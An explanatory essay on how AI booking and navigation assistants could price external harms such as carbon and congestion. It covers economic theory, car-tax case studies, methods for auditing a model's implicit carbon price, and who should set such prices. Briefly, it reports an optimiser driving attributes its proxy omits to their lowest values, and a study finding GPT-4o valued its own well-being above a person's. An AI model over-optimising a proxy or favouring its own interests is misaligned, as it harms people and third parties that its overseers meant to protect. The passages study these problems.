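Suppose that the two attributes the proxy counts start at 2 each, the two it omits, diversity and well-being, start at about 6.8 each, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources to the first two, true utility rises from 17.6 to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The proxy rises the whole time, from 4 to 14.1. A test that ended before true utility declined would therefore make the incomplete objective look successful.

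Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Continued optimisation eventually drives true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy mentions, if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Second, at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough.

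Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition if the utility gained from using another unit of resources to increase an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Each attribute must also contribute to utility and use up resources independently of the others, and the resources needed to add another unit of an attribute can't shrink to zero.

The first of two remedies in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is for the robot to hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. The paper acknowledges that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

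The other remedy is for the human to keep revising the proxy. This fails if the robot wastes resources, for example by destroying a lot of one attribute for a tiny gain in another. The human's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. With an efficient robot, the human can choose a proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, let the robot make a small change, and choose again. Each step increases utility as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. Combining both remedies leads to the best feasible state if returns diminish smoothly.

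### A short list of flights

An assistant choosing between flights A and B satisfies some of these assumptions. Its penalty leaves out some effects, such as contrails and aircraft noise, and diminishing returns are plausible.

But the assistant picks one flight from a list and stops, so it can't keep optimising. Suppose flight B does $10 more noise damage than A, perhaps because it comes in to land over a town at night. At $185 a tonne, B scores $3.50 better than A, so the assistant books B and the true loss is $6.50. The loss from an incomplete penalty can't exceed the largest gap in unpriced harm between flights on the list.

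Pricing only some effects does not necessarily make the others worse. A newer aircraft may burn less fuel and also make less noise, in which case a carbon penalty reduces both harms.

The theorem is more relevant to the provider than to one booking. If millions of bookings go to flights with low listed emissions, airlines have a reason to cut the listed figure by the cheapest means, even if that adds noise or contrails. The flights on offer then get worse on the unpriced harms year after year. The theorem also fits better if the provider puts the penalty in a training reward and gives the assistant open-ended tasks, since a long training process can find options that nobody thought to list. Even then, "arbitrarily low" is too strong, because an actual harm usually has a physical maximum.

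### Second best and unmeasured work

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster addressed a version of this problem in 1956 with the theory of second best. If one condition for an efficient economy cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Correcting one price may therefore make things worse while another stays wrong.

A toll shows how to adjust for this. Suppose a car on the main road causes $10 of delay, and a car on the side streets causes $6 of noise and danger that nobody charges for. If every driver who leaves the main road takes the side streets, each departure removes only $4 of harm, so the best toll is $4. If half of them take the train instead, and the train trip does no harm, each departure removes $7 on average and the best toll is $7. In general:

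best price = damage avoided − unpriced damage added elsewhere

For the trip past the school, the diversion avoids $2.54 of delay and carbon damage but adds $3.10 of noise and danger. The formula gives a negative number, so having no penalty would be better than having the one the assistant applied.

The toll above needs only one more piece of information than an ordinary toll, which is where the diverted drivers go, and a navigation provider can see that in its own data. Second-best theory can therefore help here, even though the theorem gives no numbers. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a *Cato Journal* article, is more dismissive, saying the theory may be useful for "blackboard demonstrations" but can't help with public issues.

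Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reach a related result about pay. Critics argue that if a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. The employer can also restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them, which makes the most sense when performance is hard to measure.

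The analogy isn't exact, because a teacher has limited hours to divide, while an assistant ranking two routes doesn't divide its effort between harms. The conflict between harms comes from the routes themselves. But the advice still applies, since a strong penalty on delay is riskier when nobody measures the effects on side streets.

### Diesel cars in Ireland and France

On 1 July 2008, Ireland changed its car taxes to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The purchase tax and the annual ownership tax, previously based on engine size, were now based on the car's rated emissions per kilometre. Petrov and Ryan (2019), in *Vehicle Tax Design and Car Purchase Choices*, used British car sales to predict what Irish buyers would otherwise have done, and estimated that the initial change cut the average rating of new cars by 8 to 11 grams per kilometre.

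Buyers achieved much of this by switching to diesel. Diesel engines tend to emit less carbon dioxide than petrol engines but more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute local air and damage health. Diesel's share of new cars jumped to about 80% within a month. Petrov and Ryan attribute between 18 and 29 percentage points of that share to the 2008 change, depending on how they allow for later policies and other influences.

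*Co-benefits?* (2013) modelled the result for 2020. Carbon dioxide from private cars would be 7% lower than without the tax change, and NOx would be 28% higher. NOx still fell over time in every scenario, but more slowly with the tax change. The percentages don't show whether the reform did net harm, since that depends on the damage per unit of each pollutant. According to the summary of *An assessment of the social costs and benefits of vehicle tax reform*, an OECD study, the side effects reduced the overall benefits.

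Ireland also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Simulations in a document from the country's parliament, the Oireachtas (2018), suggest that raising the diesel rate to match would cut NOx by 3.8% and particulates by 4.1%, and bring in over €500 million.

From January 2008, France paid buyers of low-emission cars up to €1,000 and charged buyers of high-emission cars up to €2,600. Total car sales rose by an estimated 13%, and the new cars were cheaper to run, so people drove more. Diesel cars accounted for three-quarters of the extra distance.

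D'Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2013), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, estimated that the policy harmed the environment. Teusch and Braathen explain that the short-run estimate, an extra 169,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a quarter, came mainly from manufacturing more cars. They estimate a saving of 4.8 million tonnes over the 15 years they assume the cars stay on the road. But they also count congestion, accidents, air pollution, lost revenue and the effects on buyers and manufacturers, which together outweighed the climate benefit in the policy's first year. France has since revised the scheme several times.

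The French payments are a reason not to give clean options a bonus. If an assistant added $20 to the score of every low-emission flight, some trips would score higher than staying at home only because of the bonus. A penalty on emissions avoids this because it can only lower a trip's score.

### When users switch assistants

Users can also escape a penalty by moving to an assistant that doesn't have one, though it is unclear how many would. In a rough parallel, the average emissions rating of new cars in Ireland rose sharply in June 2008, the month before the new tax took effect. Petrov and Ryan suggest that people hurried to buy high-emission cars while the old rules still applied.

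A provider can estimate the net effect per original booking like this:

net effect = (1 − *m*) × *g* − *m* × *h*

Here *m* is the share of bookings that leave, *g* is the net gain from each booking that stays, and *h* is the loss from each one that leaves. If the penalty switches everyone from A to B, *g* is B's $3.50 advantage at $185 a tonne. Users who leave and book A elsewhere would have booked A anyway, so *h* is zero. If 20% leave, the average gain per booking falls to $2.80, but it can't become a loss.

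The new penalty can do net harm if the assistant was already preventing other harms. Suppose its existing penalties are worth an average of $7 per booking, so *h* is $7, and the rival has none. The new penalty then does net harm once more than a third of bookings move to the rival. The share of users who leave can understate the loss. If 10% of users leave but they are frequent flyers who make 40% of the bookings, the new penalty causes a net loss of 70 cents per original booking.

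The provider could measure *m* by applying the flight penalty to a random group of users and comparing their total bookings with everyone else's. Estimating *h* is harder because the provider can't see what users book after they leave, so it would have to survey them or assume they take the cheapest fare.

Comparing the months before and after a launch would be a poor substitute. In Ireland, the average rating of new cars fell by about 35 grams per kilometre in a single month, more than three times the 8 to 11 grams that Petrov and Ryan attribute to the tax. June's rush had made the starting point unusually high.

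### Choosing a remedy

When the provider can measure harms that substitute for each other, the best remedy is to price them. The prices needn't be exact. On the trip past the school, the assistant returns to the main road if its prices for noise and danger are at least two-thirds of the true values. Ireland eventually did this for cars by adding a NOx charge to its purchase tax. According to ESRI (2024), an Irish research institute, the charge is €5 for each of the first 40 milligrams a car emits per kilometre, €15 for each of the next 40 and €25 for each one beyond that. The charge is therefore €200 for a car that emits 40 milligrams per kilometre and €1,300 for one that emits 100.

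Setting weaker penalties takes less information, but it gives up gains where harm isn't moving to effects without a price. To keep the driver off the residential streets, the provider would have to cut its penalties for delay and carbon dioxide to less than a fifth of their full value. If it did that everywhere, the carbon price would fall below $37 a tonne and the assistant would go back to booking flight A. Weaker penalties therefore make sense only for the kinds of choice where the provider has seen harm shift.

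Limits on how far an assistant's choices may shift come closest to holding constant the attributes its objective doesn't mention. A navigation assistant could refuse to send through traffic down residential streets, or cap the extra cars per hour on each one. Google's experiment in ten cities used a mild version of this, favouring detours on similar types of road. A limit seems the better choice for the streets around a school, where many people would refuse to put a price on the harm. Limits also block some worthwhile detours, and the traffic may move to a road that nobody thought to protect.

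Only monitoring can catch harms that the provider failed to anticipate. The provider could count its users' trips on each type of road, check accident records and noise complaints, and compare places that have the penalty with places that don't. Monitoring does little good unless somebody acts on the results. The rise in Irish diesel sales was visible within a month, but the 1% surcharge on diesel cars that Petrov and Ryan describe was planned for January 2019, more than ten years later. At that point, many of the cars people had bought in response to the tax were still on the road. A navigation provider can withdraw a bad detour the same day if it has decided in advance how many extra cars on a street are too many.

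## Measuring the prices a language model already applies

A provider can test the assistant before launch, whereas it has to wait for accident records and noise complaints. A language model with no penalty in its objective still has to choose between flights A and B, and its choice puts a limit on the carbon price it applies. Booking B implies a price of at least $15 for 100 kg of carbon dioxide, or $150 a tonne, and booking A implies a price of at most that. A model's implicit price is the price per unit of harm that would explain its choices, and a model can have one that nobody at the company chose.

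The provider needs to know what price the model already applies before adding its own. Suppose the model already acts as though a tonne of emissions costs $80, and the provider tells it to count $185 a tonne. If the model adds the two, the effective price is $265. When flight B avoids only 60 kg, its break-even price is $250 a tonne, so the assistant would book B even though A is the better choice at $185.

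### Building the test

The audit starts with pairs of flights that differ only in fare and emissions, and the tester has to vary the two differences independently. If every extra $10 of fare came with another 100 kg avoided, all the pairs would have a break-even price of $100 a tonne. The answers could then show only whether the model's price is above or below $100. Combining four fare differences with four emissions differences gives 16 pairs, with these break-even prices per tonne:

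| Extra fare for the cleaner flight | 20 kg avoided | 50 kg avoided | 100 kg avoided | 200 kg avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $250 | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| $10 | $500 | $200 | $100 | $50 |
| $20 | $1,000 | $400 | $200 | $100 |
| $40 | $2,000 | $800 | $400 | $200 |

A few extra pairs work as checks. In some, one flight is both cheaper and cleaner, so the model should always choose it. In others, the two flights are identical.

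Many models favour whichever option comes first, so the tester shows each pair in both orders and shuffles the sequence of questions. Repeating each of the 16 pairs 20 times in each order produces 640 choices. Repeating the same prompt shows how often the model's choice changes, but it adds almost nothing at a temperature of zero, where the model gives its most likely answer every time. The tester should therefore also vary the wording, the dates and the base fares.

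The next step is to fit the logit model used earlier to turn choices into dollars, with an extra term for position:

log-odds of choosing the first flight = *α* − *b* × (its extra fare) − *h* × (its extra emissions)

Here *α* measures the advantage of coming first, *b* the effect of a dollar and *h* the effect of a kilogram. The implicit price is *h* / *b*. If *b* is 0.06 and *h* is 0.009, the price is 15 cents a kilogram, or $150 a tonne.

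The ratio needs an interval because both coefficients are estimates. Suppose the standard errors are 10% of *b* and 20% of *h*, and the two errors are unrelated. The standard error of the ratio is then about √(0.10² + 0.20²), or 22%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly $84 to $216. This approximation, called the delta method, is unreliable when *b* is close to zero. Four times as many varied choices would halve the interval's width.

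Some models choose too consistently for the formula to be fitted. If a model chooses the cleaner flight at every break-even price up to $100 and rejects it at $200 and above, larger coefficients always fit slightly better, so the software never reaches a final estimate. The implicit price is still clearly between $100 and $200, and the tester can narrow that range by adding pairs with break-even prices inside it.

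Before each word, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word it could produce next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" plays the same role as the difference in utility in a logit model of choice. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect, a tester can read that gap directly instead of estimating it from hundreds of sampled answers.

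### Four flights from New York to Los Angeles

An early test of this kind shows how much a single question leaves open. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave six language models 30 tasks, 100 times each, and gave the same tasks to 100 crowdworkers in the United States. One task was to pick a return flight from this list:

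| Position | Fare | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| First | $420 or $440 | 410 kg |
| Second | $419 | 450 kg |
| Third | $429 | 435 kg |
| Fourth | $400 | 450 kg |

The researchers tried fares of $400, $420 and $440 for the cleanest flight, but they describe its fare in the main test only as "more expensive", which fits either of the higher two. The cleanest flight emits 40 kg less than the cheapest one, so choosing it implies a carbon price of at least $500 a tonne at a fare of $420, and at least $1,000 at $440. Someone who valued a tonne at $185 would take the cheapest flight in both cases.

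People chose the cleanest flight 28% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B chose it about half the time, and the other four models between 0% and 17%. The researchers collected these answers in August and September 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models.

Even for those models, the percentages don't reveal the carbon price a model applies. Gemini 1.5 Pro never chose the cleanest flight, but a model would do the same with a carbon price of either zero or $185. A rate of 50% could come from a model that valued a tonne at exactly the break-even price, or from one that ignored the numbers and guessed. Only a test with many fares and emissions figures can separate these explanations.

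No carbon price would justify choosing the second or third flight. The second costs $19 more than the fourth and emits the same amount. The third costs $29 more than the fourth and avoids 15 kg, which is $1,933 a tonne, and anyone willing to pay that much would do better with the first. Yet Arunasalam and colleagues report that 44% of people chose a high-emission flight. Another 28% chose the cleanest, so about 28% must have chosen something else. Nobody was spending real money, so some people may not have compared the figures carefully.

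The order of the list is a bigger problem. The flight with the lowest emissions came first and the cheapest came last, so a model that tended to pick the first option would appear to favour low emissions. When the researchers reordered the options in two of their tasks, all six models' answers changed substantially, but no order brought them close to the human pattern.

The results also varied between versions of one model family, with Llama 2 never choosing the cleanest flight. When asked how to travel from New York to Boston, all six models recommended the train every time, while only 60% of people did. A model's choice between two flights may therefore be a poor predictor of its choice between a flight and a train, where convenience also matters.

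### Estimates from 2026

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the full audit in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They gave three models 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel to choose between, varied the price and six amenities, and fitted a logit model to the choices. Unlike emissions, hotel amenities harm nobody, but the method would be the same. The table shows each model's estimated willingness to pay for three of the amenities, in Hong Kong dollars a night, next to estimates from an earlier study of hotel guests.

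| Amenity | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

In the basic test, all three models sensibly favoured lower prices and better rooms. The researchers left out several smaller models because some consistently picked the first option and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

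The amounts depended heavily on presentation. Swapping the order of the two rooms in each pair raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365. Removing the description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Adding a description of sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. A booking site could presumably change an assistant's implicit carbon price by describing emissions at length or only briefly.

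Information about the user had an even larger effect. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. This is probably because price then had almost no effect on Gemini's choice, so the price coefficient was close to zero. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheapest room.

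A tester can also ask a model for a price directly, without giving it choices. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models how much a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost and how much economic damage it does. Most answers were between €50 and €200, below the €300 that Germany's environment agency recommended for 2024. (Two of the paper's authors work for the agency.) Eleven models gave figures of up to about €100, close to the price of an EU permit. In dollars, €50 to €200 is about $58 to $233, so some of these models should book flight A and others flight B.

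Most models put the damage from a tonne at least as high as the price it "should" have, and many put it higher. Two reasonable versions of the question can get different answers, which is a reason for caution in using a model's stated price. The problem was much worse for ecosystems, where asking a model how many billions to spend on preserving them, instead of how many trillions, could change its answer by orders of magnitude.

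The stated prices were also only weakly related to the models' other environmental answers. On a German survey of environmental attitudes, 19 of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both concern and beliefs. The changes in behaviour they recommended would cut a person's emissions by anywhere from under 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes a year. A model's answers can therefore express concern about the climate and recommend large cuts, yet give a price close to that of a permit.

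Kunkel and colleagues also tested three models with users who introduced themselves, for example as a chief financial officer. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' attitudes shifted by an average of 0.74 points for GPT-5.2, 1.63 for Grok 4.1 and 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These shifts are in attitudes, not prices, but they are a good reason to include different users in a carbon audit.

### Stable rankings and unstable amounts

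A July 2026 study by Buchanan and Foster helps explain why rankings can look sensible while the amounts vary. They asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. Every model was risk-averse, though the degree varied by developer. The models almost always rejected an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and they ranked investments consistently, so if they preferred X to Y and Y to Z, they preferred X to Z.

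The models did worse on two other checks. When both labels described the same investment, each should have received half the probability, but the models often favoured one label. Adding a third investment that was worse than the other two should not have affected the preference between them, but it often changed how strong that preference was. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects choices only when the model is close to indifferent.

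A model's implicit carbon price is the extra cost per tonne of emissions avoided at which it is indifferent between a cleaner flight and a cheaper one. This price can be hard to measure, because a model may reliably take the cleaner flight at $25 a tonne and reliably refuse it at $2,000, yet give answers in between that depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question.

### Forced choices and exchange rates

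Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to compare goods that people don't usually price. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, fitted a utility to each outcome, and modelled the utility of *N* units of a good as:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that have equal utility. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own well-being more than that of a middle-class American.

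The same formula would fit a carbon penalty poorly. It makes the hundredth tonne count for about a hundredth as much as the first, whereas each tonne from one provider's bookings does almost the same damage. A tester should start with a straight line for emissions and check whether it fits.

Forced choice also hides indifference. A model that treated all lives as equal would still have to answer A or B. Suppose the logit for one answer is higher by 0.02, only because a country's name is more common in the training text. The model gives that answer 50.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, but every time at a temperature of zero, so the tester sees what looks like a firm preference.

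Allowing a third answer, such as "no preference", would reveal some of these cases. But a model may use that answer to avoid a sensitive question, so the tester should run both versions and compare them. Reading the probabilities is better where the developer makes them available.

### When a ratio counts as a price

Almost any set of choices produces a ratio of coefficients, so the ratio alone proves very little. Calling it a price is a stronger claim, because a price should predict the model's choices in cases the tester hasn't shown it.

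Three of the 16 pairs in the table provide a simple test of this. Paying $5 to avoid 50 kg, $10 to avoid 100 kg and $20 to avoid 200 kg all have a break-even price of $100 a tonne. A model with an implicit price of $150 should usually choose the cleaner flight in all three. If it pays the extra $5 but not the extra $20, it may be applying a limit of about $15 to the extra fare, regardless of the emissions avoided.

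The estimate should also stay about the same under changes that don't matter, such as listing the flights in a different order, giving emissions in tonnes instead of kilograms or converting the fares to euros. If the estimate is $150 with one wording and $400 with another, the provider should report that range even if each estimate has a narrow interval, because each interval covers only the noise within one wording.

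The most demanding test is to use the price to predict other kinds of choices. The tester can estimate the price from flights, use it to predict choices between hotels, delivery options or trains, then check it against the bookings the assistant makes when it searches real websites. The check against real bookings is easy to skip and probably the most important step, because a price measured in a test may not carry over.

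A price measured in an audit might not hold in the finished assistant if the model is adopting a persona. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a model may be answering as it predicts some persona would, or following a process unrelated to preferences. A provider can use an implicit price without settling that question, because the price only describes the model's choices. But if a persona produces the price, a different system prompt could remove it, so the audit should use the same prompt and tools as the finished assistant.

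The precision needed depends on the decision. An interval of $84 to $216 a tonne is narrow enough to predict that the model won't pay 5 cents more for pasta that avoids 10 grams of emissions, but too wide to predict whether it will choose flight A or flight B, because their break-even price is in the middle of the interval.

### Testing an instructed price

Once a provider has told the model to count each tonne as a cost of $185, it can test the model's response by repeating the whole audit under several instructed prices. Checking only that the assistant now books flight B is a weaker test, because a model with an effective price of $160 or $1,000 would book B too. The table shows three invented models, each with an implicit price of $80 before any instruction.

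| Instructed price | Measured, if the model follows it | Measured, if it adds its own $80 | Measured, if it goes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $80 | $40 |
| $185 | $185 | $265 | $132.50 |
| $400 | $400 | $480 | $240 |

The measured price should rise by a dollar for each dollar in the instruction, and it should be zero when the instruction is zero. For the model that adds its own $80, the provider could tell it that the price replaces any other concern about emissions, or lower the instruction to $105. For the model that moves only halfway to the instructed price, an instruction of $290 would produce $185, but that correction could easily fail with the next version.

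The zero row also tests whether mentioning carbon dioxide is enough to change the measured price. If the measured price rises from $80 to $200 when the prompt mentions carbon dioxide but sets its price at $0, the model is reacting to the subject and not to the number.

The tester can then make the task harder in stages. In the first stage, the prompt contains both fares and both emissions figures. In the second, the model has to find the emissions figures itself. In the third, the user also gives a reason to prefer the cheaper fare, such as being a student with little money. An error in the first stage means the model gets the arithmetic or the weight on emissions wrong. If errors appear only in the second, the model is probably failing to look up the figures. If they appear only in the third, the user's description is overriding the price on emissions.

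Training may be able to set a price more firmly than an instruction can. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model to have chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. This is encouraging, but choosing between two investments with stated risks is much easier than making a booking when the assistant has to find the emissions itself.

If the measured price still differs too much from the instructed one, the provider can put the price in the ranking software, which does the arithmetic exactly. That leaves less to audit, mainly whether the model books the flight the software ranks first.

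## Who should set the weights

An audit can show that an assistant applies $185 a tonne, but not whether anyone had the right to choose that price for millions of users. The price also depends on several separate decisions, and the same person may not be well placed to make all of them.

### Four decisions inside one price

Some decisions are about facts, such as how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, while the discount rate and the equity weights are matters of value. Scope is the choice of which harms count, and whose. Strength is how much of the resulting price the assistant applies. If a provider accepts a price of $185 a tonne but applies half of it, the effective price is $92.50, and its assistant books flight A instead of flight B.

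The price of emissions can change about sevenfold depending only on where damage is counted. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, compared two official estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020, both at a 3% discount rate. The estimate was $50 counting damage worldwide and $7 counting only damage within the United States. Better climate science wouldn't settle which one to use.

| Decision | Example | Who should make it |
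|---|---|---|
| Facts | Damage from one more tonne | An independent expert body |
| Values | Discount rate, equity weights | An elected government or a citizens' panel |
| Scope | Whether noise or losses abroad count | The same, after hearing from the people affected |
| Strength | Full price or half | A road authority for congestion, users within limits for carbon |

Who should set a penalty's strength has a different answer for congestion than for carbon, because opting out has different effects. A driver who switches off the congestion penalty takes the place on the bridge that somebody else gave up, so the scheme can fail. A traveller who switches off the carbon penalty adds 100 kg of emissions but leaves other travellers' savings intact.

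The American interagency group on the social cost of carbon decided questions of fact and value together. GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) describes how it worked. Two White House offices convened the group in 2009, and four more offices and six federal agencies took part. It made its key decisions by consensus. It weighted three academic models equally and agreed on a few inputs, including the discount rates. It published the limitations of its estimates, and in 2013 it raised the estimates by about 50% after the developers updated their models.

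That is a competent way to handle the facts, but the group had no duty to document its meetings. An outsider could read the agreed discount rates without learning who had argued for what. The group also had no protection from the next president. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Prioritizes Fossil Fuel Development and Rolls Back Climate Action* lists the group's abolition and the withdrawal of all its guidance among the new administration's measures.

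### Six candidates

| Candidate | Competence | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | High on traffic and bookings, lower on climate | Nobody elected it | Its revenue | All its users |
| National regulator | High, with expert staff | Answers to voters | The next election | One country |
| Independent expert body | High on facts | Whatever a legislature delegates | Small, if members have no industry ties | Set by its mandate |
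| Citizens' panel | Enough, after hearing experts | Good on questions of value | Small | Usually one country |
| Users | High on their own time and tastes | Over their own money | They pay the extra fare | Their own bookings |
| Affected third parties | High on the harm they suffer | They bear the harm | They don't pay the extra fare | None over the assistant |

At present the provider usually decides by default, as Google did when it chose which road segments to penalise in its ten-city experiment.

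Some economists would rather have carbon prices set by a body modelled on a central bank. LSE Blogs' *Creating an independent carbon authority might offer a solution* compares climate policy with monetary policy. A generous supply of money brings gains now and inflation later, so governments hand control of it to an independent bank. Climate policy may involve a similar conflict between growth now and the later gains from cutting emissions. *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* (Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues, 2014) analyses the debate over giving such a body control of the EU's permit market. Worldcrunch's *A BCC is needed to keep CO2 emissions in check* proposes a European "Central Bank of Carbon" that would set a single price and report to the European Parliament. An AI provider faces much the same temptation as a government to favour immediate gains, because users notice an extra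 $15 on a fare but not 100 kg of carbon dioxide.

Those are proposals, but New Zealand already operates a weaker version. Its Climate Change Commission recommends limits and price controls for the country's emission permits, and the government decides. In 2022 the Commission advised selling fewer permits and raising a trigger price, according to Simpson Grierson's *Climate Change*. The government refused because it feared that businesses would pass the cost on to consumers, the NZ Herald reports, and the carbon price then plummeted. A lawyers' group took the climate minister to court, and he acknowledged that the decision had been a mistake. The judge ordered him to reconsider but didn't choose a price. The legal test he had failed to apply allows some departures from the country's emissions budgets if the minister can justify them, according to Russell McVeagh's *Government increases emissions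 prices following successful judicial review*.

The same group also challenged the Commission's own advice on emissions budgets, and lost in the New Zealand Court of Appeal (*Lawyers for Climate Action NZ Inc v Climate Change Commission* (2025)). But winning a lawsuit doesn't protect an expert body from the legislature. In November 2025 the government announced that the Commission would no longer have to advise on the country's emissions reduction plans, and that the public would lose its say on emissions budgets. A former commissioner called the changes "worrying" (RNZ (2025)). A bill to amend the climate law reached Parliament in July 2026.

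Expert bodies have no special authority over values, and AI companies have tried asking the public what it values. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They trained a model on statements that had support across different groups of voters. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of the document.

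These exercises show that a company can turn public input into training data or rules. But they are poor precedents for a carbon price, because the companies chose the questions and kept the final say. Selecting for agreement across groups also tends to remove divisive statements, and a price of $185 a tonne would be divisive. A panel on the discount rate would need time to hear evidence, and it would need members from more than one country if the price applies in more than one.

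No panel can include people born in 2100. Someone has to represent them, and that representative will be guessing at what they would want.

### A provider's commercial interests

Suppose a provider earns $8 on each flight booking, and a carbon penalty that moves everyone from flight A to flight B makes 5% of users leave. The provider loses 40 cents per original booking. At $185 a tonne, the rest of the world gains $3.33 after subtracting the users' extra fares. Because the provider bears the loss and gets none of the gain, its most profitable carbon price is zero.

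Commissions can reverse that. If the airline behind flight B pays the provider 5% of the fare and the airline behind A pays 2%, the provider earns $20.75 on B and $8 on A, so it now prefers any emissions price above $150 a tonne. Because honest estimates vary widely, a dishonest provider can cite a respectable study for $185, and one with the opposite interest can cite another for $51.

A provider has even more room to favor its own business when it chooses which harms to include. For example, a provider that sells charging sessions for electric cars might use only accurate prices, and price exhaust fumes in full, but leave out congestion, which electric cars cause as much as other cars do.

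A ban on commissions would remove one of the provider's motives but not its fear of losing users. As a more general safeguard, the provider could calculate its expected revenue at several carbon prices and give the results to an auditor. If revenue jumps at exactly the price the provider chose, the auditor should ask it to justify that price with more than a citation.

### Combining different answers

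Suppose three parties have a say in the carbon price. A travellers' association wants $60 a tonne, a regulator wants $120, and a coalition of farmers in hot countries wants $300. Each prefers results closer to its own figure. Flight B's break-even price is $150 a tonne.

| Method | Resulting price | Flight booked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $160 | B |
| Median | $120 | A |
| Majority vote between $0 and $200 | $200 | B |
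| Majority vote between $0 and $300 | $0 | A |

Using the mean encourages people to exaggerate. If the travellers claim to want $0, the mean falls to $140 and the assistant books A. If the farmers then claim to want $600, the mean rises to $240 and the assistant books B again. The regulator, which answered honestly, has lost most of its influence.

Exaggeration doesn't move the median. The travellers can report $0 and the farmers $1,000, and the median stays at $120. A party can shift it only by reporting a value on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what that party wants. But the median is easy to manipulate by adding members. If two airline-funded groups join and each asks for $0, it drops to $60.

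If the weights are set by a vote, whoever drafts the options holds the power. The regulator prefers a carbon price of $200 to none, but prefers none to $300, so a chair who wants no carbon price should offer $300 as the alternative rather than $200.

Deciding each part of the price separately can also produce a different price from deciding the whole. Suppose the travellers get their $60 by applying damage of $240 a tonne at 25% strength, while the regulator and the farmers apply damage of $120 and $300 at full strength. The median damage is $240 and the median strength is 100%, so deciding the parts separately gives $240 a tonne, twice the median of the three complete prices. A group that decides several parts should therefore see the resulting price and vote on complete packages.

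The median seems the better rule for values, where the parties have something to gain from the answer, as long as someone neutral controls the membership. The mean is still right for facts, and an expert body can average its estimates if its members have no stake in the result. Even then, the choice of which estimates to include matters, because replacing one of the interagency group's three models with a different one would have changed its average.

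### Davidson and MacAskill's case for prosocial AI

Who sets a carbon price would matter less if the price were uncontroversial. In *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill propose a standard based on what is uncontroversial. They compare an AI system to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it delays him. They argue that AI systems should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful, because small tendencies add up as these systems make more of society's decisions.

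They consider the objection that companies could use such "prosocial drives" to impose their own values or gain influence, for example by steering opinion on regulation. They answer that the drives should be transparent and uncontroversial. That would rule out an AI system taking opportunities to expand or restrict access to abortion, since many people would consider either harmful. They suggest basing what counts as uncontroversial on what all users would want if asked how the models should behave everywhere, including in other people's conversations.

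A congestion penalty does well on this test. Random routing in the two-road example shortened everyone's average trip, so drivers have a selfish reason to want every copy of the assistant to route this way. The penalty is close to uncontroversial, although a reader commenting on the Forethought essay claims that every social drive is controversial.

The choice between flights A and B doesn't count as uncontroversial, because the better booking depends on the discount rate. A flight that avoids 100 kg of emissions for $3 is more likely to qualify, although even that isn't worth the money by Agarwala and Tol's estimate. If "uncontroversial" means that nobody objects, hardly any carbon price qualifies.

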